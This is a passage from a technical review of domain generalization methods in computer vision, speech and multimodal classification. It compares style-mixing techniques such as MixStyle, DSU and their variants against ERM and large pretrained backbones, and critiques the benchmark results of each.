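Holding out the sketches in PACS therefore no longer creates an unseen domain for a CLIP backbone, though CLIP is no less useful for classifying sketches. On the satellite images, where CLIP's pretraining data presumably helped less, starting from CLIP rather than a ResNet-50 gained only 0.1 points. Starting from DINOv2 gained 6.7, so the pretraining method also matters.

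### What remains to improve

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) looked for the images on which fine-tuning still fails. Before fine-tuning a public version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, they measured the cosine similarity between its features for each image and its features for the correct label, written in a form such as "a photo of a dog". This alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. Similar images in the pretraining data are therefore not enough if the network has not learned to connect them with the right concept.

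They removed images from the five DomainBed datasets that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those that scored above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They then divided the remaining images at a score of 0.21. The table gives average accuracy, and only the last column includes the discarded images.

| Method | High alignment | Low alignment | Original datasets |
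|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| training that includes the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning with ERM lowered the pretrained network's accuracy on PACS from 97.0% zero-shot to 85.2%. A method can therefore gain a lot just by preserving what the backbone learned in pretraining. CLIPood does this by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and using CLIP's text features in its loss.

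Images with low alignment leave more room for improvement, but less than CLIPood's full 27.6-point drop. The network trained on the target domain also drops, by 15.2 points, so more than half of CLIPood's drop is not due to the change of domain. Teterwak and colleagues found that the labelled object tends to be smaller in low-alignment images, which would make them harder for any classifier.

On low-alignment images, CLIPood is still 18.7 points behind the network trained on the target. TerraIncognita accounts for about two thirds of this gap, as CLIPood scores 19.9% there and the target-trained network scores 83.2%. On the low-alignment images of PACS, where the domains differ in artistic style, the gap is only 5.7 points. The largest remaining problem in these benchmarks is therefore recognising animals at new camera locations.

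### Gains that depend on a frozen backbone

A method can also look better than it is if researchers test it only on fixed features. SaCRL, the method that *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* proposed, chooses between three possible causal assumptions. The features should be independent of the domain, or be independent of it once the label is known, or else make the label independent of it, which is close to IRM's condition. SaCRL measures how far the features violate each condition, $V_k$, and gives most weight to the one that they violate least:

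$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\beta V_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta V_j}} .$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour one condition. The main tests used a small network trained on features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18.

| Dataset, frozen ResNet-18 | ERM | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| VLCS | 74.3 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Office-Home | 56.5 | 56.1 | 59.6 |

These gains of 2.1 to 4.4 points over ERM come partly from oracle selection, since the strength of the penalty was chosen by accuracy on the test domain. Yu and colleagues' linear probe on a frozen ResNet-18, a simpler classifier on the same architecture, did better on PACS (66.7%) and Office-Home (62.3%) but worse on VLCS (75.6%). The small network may have overfitted to the source features, and SaCRL's penalty may have reduced some of that overfitting.

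Fine-tuning the whole ResNet-18 removed SaCRL's lead on the photographs of PACS, where SaCRL, ERM and IRM all scored about 95% over three seeds. The paper tested full fine-tuning only on photographs, so the result may not hold on sketches. With the frozen backbone, SaCRL reached 40.5% on sketches, far below the roughly 69% that ordinary fine-tuned ERM reached in the MixStyle and DSU papers.

### Channel statistics in a vision transformer

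MixStyle and DSU were designed for convolutional networks, but many of the strongest backbones are now vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a token, a list of numbers with one entry per channel. Attention layers then update each token using information from all the others. *TFS-ViT* (Noori, Cheraghalikhani and colleagues, 2023) computes each channel's mean and standard deviation over an image's tokens instead of its spatial positions.

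The formula is otherwise the same, but the statistics may capture different information. In the early stages of a ResNet, each position depends on a small part of the image, so averaging over positions mostly records local colour and texture. In a transformer, a token can contain information about the whole image after one attention layer, so the averages may also reflect the object's shape.

The classifier's input also differs. A ResNet's classifier receives only the channel means of the last stage, which is why MixStyle fails when applied at that stage. Many transformers classify from a separate class token, so replacing the channel means would not remove everything that distinguishes the image. Noori and colleagues did not test this because they limited the changes to the first three quarters of the layers.

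Experiments with DeiT-Small, a transformer about the size of a ResNet-50, suggest that mixing statistics still helps. They used DomainBed's code and source validation. Applying MixStyle's formula to all tokens raised accuracy on PACS from 84.9% to 86.4%, with most of the gain on sketches (72.6% to 76.7%). The spread of the ERM baseline is 0.9 points, so the average gain is encouraging but not certain.

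Changing only some of the tokens worked better. Accuracy rose to 87.3% with a random subset, 87.5% with the tokens that receive the most attention from the class token, and 87.3% with those that receive the least. Leaving some tokens unchanged therefore seems to matter more than which ones they are. Changing randomly chosen layers was usually better than changing the first ones, which is consistent with style being less concentrated in the early layers than it is in a ResNet, although the extra randomness may also help.

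The random-subset version also beat ERM on the other four DomainBed datasets, by 0.7 points on Office-Home, 1.1 on DomainNet, 1.4 on VLCS and 5.2 on TerraIncognita. MixStyle had lost 7 to 10 points on Office-Home and DomainNet with a ResNet-50, but the placement of its modules was fixed in advance in that test. Noori and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of layers and the share of tokens, so better tuning may explain part of the difference.

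They did not test DSU, and their transformers had much weaker pretraining than CLIP or DINOv2. Zhu et al. and Teterwak et al. did test those backbones, but not with MixStyle or DSU. Either method would have little left to gain on PACS with such backbones, and perturbing the features might even make fine-tuning damage them faster. A more informative test would use TerraIncognita and FMoW and compare against a baseline that already protects the pretrained weights.

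## Single-source training, speech, segmentation and other data

MixStyle takes its new styles from other training images, so it has little variety to mix when they all come from one domain. In *A Novel Cross-Perturbation for Single Domain Generalization*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2023) compare methods in this setting on PACS. They train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on one domain and score it by its average accuracy on the other three.

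| Method | Trained on art | Trained on cartoons | Trained on photos | Trained on sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.6 | 70.2 | 40.5 | 36.0 | 53.8 |
| pAdaIN | 60.5 | 68.0 | 35.6 | 30.6 | 48.7 |
| EFDMix | 63.2 | 73.9 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 54.4 |
| DSU | 71.5 | 74.5 | 42.1 | 47.8 | 59.0 |
| RSC | 75.3 | 77.4 | 57.2 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
| CPerb | 81.7 | 81.4 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 72.1 |

The paper's caption labels these columns as test domains, but its discussion describes them as training domains. The discussion is almost certainly right, because a network pretrained on photographs should score far above 40.5% on photographs.

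With a single training source, ERM scores about 25 points lower than with three. DSU still adds 5.2 points, about as much as it added with three. It gains 11.8 points after training on sketches but only 1.6 after training on photographs. The objection that DSU adds little diversity to a single source therefore holds for the photographs but not for the sketches. DSU depends on differences between images, which can be large even within one domain.

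Methods that borrow statistics from a partner image do worse. pAdaIN, which swaps the statistics completely, scores 5.1 points below ERM. EFDMix, a relative of MixStyle that mixes the whole distribution of a channel's values, scores 0.6 points above ERM. Zhao and colleagues did not test MixStyle on its own, but Zhou and colleagues had found that it gained only about one point when each batch came from a single domain. MixStyle relies on each batch containing several styles, which is not the case in single-source training.

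RSC does not rely on assumptions about style, and it gains 10.2 points. Reruns of RSC with three sources scored 2 to 3.5 points below the published result, but a similar shortfall here would still leave it ahead of DSU.

CPerb is Zhao and colleagues' own method. It trains on four versions of each image: the original, one with altered colours, one with altered features and one with both. An extra loss penalises disagreement between the four predictions. To alter the features, CPerb splits each feature map into two patches, exchanges their statistics and adds noise as DSU does. This lets it use style differences within an image. With ordinary DSU in place of the patches, CPerb scored 70.3%, and with MixStyle 69.7%. The patches have to be large, since using nine equal patches lowered accuracy to 43.1%.

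Training on the original images and images with altered colours raised accuracy from 53.8% to 61.9%. Altering features raised it to 62.3%, and using images with both changes raised it to 69.1%. The two gains almost add up, whereas the gains from CIRL's components overlapped heavily when there were three source domains. A single domain probably lacks so much variety that each kind of alteration can supply a different part of what is missing.

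### The number of source domains

A November 2026 study, by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, varies the number of sources directly. It starts from a bound on the gap between a model's loss on new domains and its training loss. One term of the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m\,I^2K}},$$

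where $m$ is the number of source domains and $\delta$ sets the probability that the bound fails. $I$ is larger when the domains look more alike in the network's features, and $K$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the feature space. Going from three sources to six would cut this term by 29%.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG with one, two or three source domains. In a fourth setting, they added three synthetic domains to the three real ones, using MixStyle to create one from each pair. They measured the error on the target domain minus the average error on the training domains, over three seeds.

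This gap usually shrank as the number of sources grew. It fluctuated without a clear trend when the target was photographs from PACS, and the number of sources mattered less when the target was clipart from Office-Home. Wang and colleagues suggest that the photographs may resemble one of the sources and that the sources may cover clipart poorly. ImageNet pretraining explains the photograph result at least as well.

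MixStyle's synthetic domains don't meet the bound's assumption that the sources are independent draws from a population of domains, because each one is a mixture of two existing domains. A smaller gap between training and target error also need not mean better accuracy. If MixStyle raised the training error from 0 to 3% and left the target error at 20%, the gap would fall from 20 to 17 points, but the network would classify the target no better. The comparison between one, two and three real domains has a different weakness, because each extra domain also adds training images.

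### Styles from neighbours and from paintings

A network of devices can have several source domains while each device has only one, so MixStyle's assumption that a batch contains several domains fails on every device. *Decentralized Domain Generalization with Style Sharing* gives the example of cars that record street scenes at different times of day and train a shared model without a central server. In StyleDDG, the paper's method, each device sends its neighbours its model weights and the style statistics of its current batch. The neighbours shift some of their own images to the received style, push some of the resulting styles further out, and then apply MixStyle. On two datasets, the paper reports better accuracy on unseen domains than other methods achieve in the same kind of network. The extra communication is small because devices share style statistics instead of images.

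Styles can also come from outside the training data. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, trained segmentation networks on street scenes from Grand Theft Auto 5 and tested them on real street scenes from BDD100K, Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas. Before training, they restyled the game images to look like paintings. A style-transfer network encoded each image, used AdaIN to give its features a painting's channel statistics, and decoded them into a new image.

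They tested several choices with a ResNet-18:

- **Number of styles.** Drawing from 10,000 paintings helped more than making three versions of each scene from the same 15 paintings.
- **Texture.** Paintings with simple, medium and complex textures gave almost the same score, between 32.1 and 32.2 mIoU. Earlier work had suggested that complexity matters. Eisenhardt and colleagues think its effect averages out when the pool is large.
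- **Source of the styles.** Paintings worked better than styles from the game, and even better than styles from the real street scenes used for testing.

The last result suggests that the network benefits more from wide variation than from seeing the target's style in advance. FACT's tests also suggest this, since adding random noise to an image's amplitudes worked about as well as mixing them with another image's.

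The final recipe, StyleMixDG, combines these findings with several smaller additions. The scores are averages over the three test collections.

| Training images, ResNet-18 | mIoU |
|---|---|
| original game scenes | 23.1 |
| one repainted version of each, from 10,000 styles | 32.5 |
| the same, with random colour changes | 32.9 |
| the same, with several versions of each scene | 32.9 |
| the same, with some original scenes | 33.0 |
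| all of these together | 34.4 |

The 10,000 styles account for 9.3 of the 11.3 points gained. But in other networks, ordinary colour changes can produce much of the improvement. With a ResNet-50 and a different segmentation head, randomly changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue raised the score from 31.5 to 37.9, and StyleMixDG reached 40.7. With the transformer DeiT-Small, colour changes added only 1.3 points and StyleMixDG added 4.9.

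Eisenhardt and colleagues did not run MixStyle or DSU, so their results allow only an indirect comparison between whole-image stylisation and feature-level mixing. StyleMixDG reached 42.7 mIoU on Cityscapes with a ResNet-101, while the DSU paper reported 40.3 for MixStyle and 43.1 for DSU with the same backbone. However, the ERM baseline scored 28.7 in the StyleMixDG experiments and 37.0 in the DSU paper, so StyleMixDG's larger gain over ERM may come mostly from a weaker starting point.

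MixStyle can only combine the statistics of images in the batch, whereas style transfer from paintings adds statistics that no game scene has. Style transfer from other game scenes is the closest whole-image equivalent of MixStyle with one source. It performed competitively, but worse than transfer from paintings and with more variation between runs. MixStyle needs much less computation and storage because it uses neither a decoder nor a stored set of repainted images.

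Repainting can blur small objects or remove the texture that distinguishes two classes, which weakens the assumption that a change of style leaves the label intact. With a ResNet-50, StyleMixDG raised the score for roads by 35.7 points but lowered the score for trains from 3.5 to 2.8. StyleMixDG also scores lower than more elaborate methods. With a ResNet-101, it averages 41.4, against 47.5 for DIDEX, which extends the training data with a diffusion model.

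### Speech in patches

DSU describes each channel by one mean and one standard deviation. That summary suits a photograph better than a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. In speech, most of the energy lies in the lower half of the frequency range, and much of the rest is nearly empty.

Suppose the lower half of a channel has a mean that varies between recordings with a spread of 2, while the upper half is always 0. The mean over the whole channel then has a spread of 1. Ignoring changes in the standard deviation, DSU shifts both halves by the same random amount, typically about 1. This varies the lower half too little and adds energy to the upper half, where no recording has any.

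*PatchDSU* avoids this by cutting the feature map into patches and applying DSU to each separately. In the example, it would shift the lower half by about 2 and leave the upper half alone. The better of its two versions divides frequency into 6 bands and time into 10 intervals, which gives 60 patches.

The paper tests keyword spotting, in which a network recognises a few set words, such as "yes" and "stop". It uses three collections: Speech Commands (one-second recordings of single words), LibriSpeech (people reading aloud) and TED-LIUM (talks). When training and test recordings came from the same collection, PatchDSU scored an F1 of 95.9 on LibriSpeech, against 95.2 for DSU and 94.6 for ERM. On the other two collections, PatchDSU and DSU scored almost the same, and both beat ERM by 0.3 points on Speech Commands and 1.7 on TED-LIUM.

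Training on one collection and testing on another is a harder test. These are F1 scores on the set words.

| Trained on | Tested on | ERM | DSU | PatchDSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | TED-LIUM | 87.7 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| LibriSpeech | Speech Commands | 80.1 | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| Speech Commands | LibriSpeech | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| Speech Commands | TED-LIUM | 78.1 | 70.9 | 75.7 |
| TED-LIUM | LibriSpeech | 76.2 | 72.1 | 81.8 |
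| TED-LIUM | Speech Commands | 51.0 | 19.8 | 33.4 |

PatchDSU beats DSU in four of the six cases and averages 74.4 to DSU's 69.3, which supports the argument for local statistics. But ERM averages 76.2, higher than both. PatchDSU and DSU both do very badly in the last row, and without it PatchDSU would lead ERM by 1.3 points, while DSU would still trail ERM by 2.

Tuning explains part of the failure. PatchDSU alters each training example with a set probability, which was 0.1 for the network in the last two rows. Raising it to 0.7 lifted the last score from 33.4 to 70.8. The researchers identified 0.7 using validation data from the target collection, so a user with only TED-LIUM could not have done the same. Li, Dai and colleagues had found DSU insensitive to this probability on images.

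A MixStyle variant that uses statistics for each frequency had equally uneven results. It scored 75.0 in the last row, the highest of any method, but scored below ERM in four of the other five rows.

Plain DSU can work better than PatchDSU on noisy recordings. With strong white noise added to LibriSpeech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels), DSU scored 60.3, ERM 56.7 and PatchDSU 53.8. White noise fills the whole spectrogram, including its otherwise empty parts, so a uniform shift may prepare the network for it better than separate shifts to each patch.

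### Aerial images with several labels

Whole-image statistics also summarise aerial scenes with several labels poorly, as Almouradi and Aptoula argue using the example of ships and water. If water covers 90% of a scene and gives a channel the value 1, while ships cover 10% and give it the value 9, the channel's mean is 1.8, which describes neither the water nor the ships. MixStyle also uses one mixing weight for the whole image, so it cannot change the water strongly and the ships slightly.

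To compute separate statistics for each label $\ell$, they weight the feature map $x$ by an attention map $A_\ell$, whose values add up to 1 and show where the label appears:

$$\mu_{\ell,c}=\sum_{h,w}A_{\ell,h,w}\,x_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_{\ell,c}^2=\sum_{h,w}A_{\ell,h,w}\,\big(x_{c,h,w}-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^2 .$$

The attention maps come either from a small extra module or from heat maps of the network's own predictions. Each image is paired with one from another domain that shares at least one label. For each shared label, the method mixes the two images' statistics using a separate random weight. It leaves the statistics for the other labels unchanged. It then rescales the feature map once per label and blends the results according to the attention maps.

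Almouradi and Aptoula did not run DSU, but they did run CSU, the most similar method in their comparison. The table gives mAP for a ResNet-50 trained on two collections and tested on the third.

| Method | UCM | AID | DFC15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.0 | 77.5 | 50.1 | 66.5 |
| MixStyle | 78.7 | 76.8 | 53.2 | 69.5 |
| CSU | 76.1 | 78.2 | 56.3 | 70.2 |
| MixStyle per label | 77.6 | 78.3 | 57.3 | 71.0 |
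| CSU per label | 77.9 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 71.3 |
| EFDMix per label | 79.5 | 77.9 | 57.3 | 71.5 |
| trained on the target | 96.7 | 92.5 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

Every method scores higher on average with separate statistics for each label, but the gains are small compared with the variation between runs, which is often 2 to 4 points. Tuning may also account for some of the gains, because Almouradi and Aptoula made the settings of some per-label versions more aggressive after the automatic search had chosen them.

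The results for ships give the argument mixed support. On AID, ordinary MixStyle lowered average precision for ships from 32.4 to 27.4, while the per-label version raised it to 43.4, as expected if mixing made ships look like water. On the other two collections, however, ordinary MixStyle improved precision for ships and slightly outperformed the per-label version.

A test on UCM shows more directly that location matters. Replacing the attention maps with uniform ones, which restores whole-image statistics, lowered the best method's score by 2.6 points. Using one mixing weight for all labels lowered it by only 0.8 points.

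The network trained on the target collection still leads by 24 points, and style cannot explain all of that gap because the collections also differ in resolution. A pixel covers about 5 centimetres of ground in DFC15, 30 centimetres in UCM and between half a metre and 8 metres in AID. The same car therefore covers a different number of pixels in each collection, and changing channel statistics does not correct for that.

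### Video, sound and vibration

Some classifiers combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for these classifiers, similar to DomainBed. It covers six datasets and three tasks: recognising actions, diagnosing faults in motors and judging sentiment. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, none of them MixStyle, DSU, RSC or CIRL. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random ones, chose the best using source data, and retrained with those settings on two more seeds. They trained 7,402 networks in total.

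The table gives average accuracy when training on all domains but one.

| Task | Inputs | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actions in three kitchens | video, sound | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| actions by humans, animals and cartoons | video, sound | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
| motor faults | vibration, sound | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| sentiment | video, sound, text | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

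Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which fits the sentiment results, but the gains of 8.3 points on motor faults and 5.1 on kitchen actions are larger than any MixStyle or RSC achieved in DomainBed. The benchmark also includes other combinations of inputs for the two action datasets, giving ten comparisons of average accuracy in total. Three methods beat ERM in all ten: MOOSA by 1.0 to 8.3 points, CMRF by 0.4 to 5.0 and JAT by 0.5 to 4.1. MOOSA also trains the network on puzzles that require it to relate one input to another. The ranking is otherwise unstable. For example, MBCD was the best method on kitchen actions but came last on motor faults.

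MixStyle and DSU were designed for a network with one kind of input. A network with several kinds can come to depend on one of them. On the dataset of humans, animals and cartoons, removing the sound at test time lowered the score by at most 3.2 points, while removing the video lowered it by 36.5 to 43.9. Neither method addresses this problem, because varying the style of each input would not train the network to work without one.

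Large pretrained models again do best where the shift is visual. Without any training on the benchmark, CLIP scored 91.1% on humans, animals and cartoons, 20 points above the best specialised method. On kitchen actions, the best of these models scored 39.7%, far below ERM.

ERM also did better here with more sources, averaging 51.3% on a new kitchen after training on one kitchen and 59.8% after training on two. Part of that 8.5-point improvement may come from the additional data, but the improvement is larger than any specialised method's lead over ERM in either setting.
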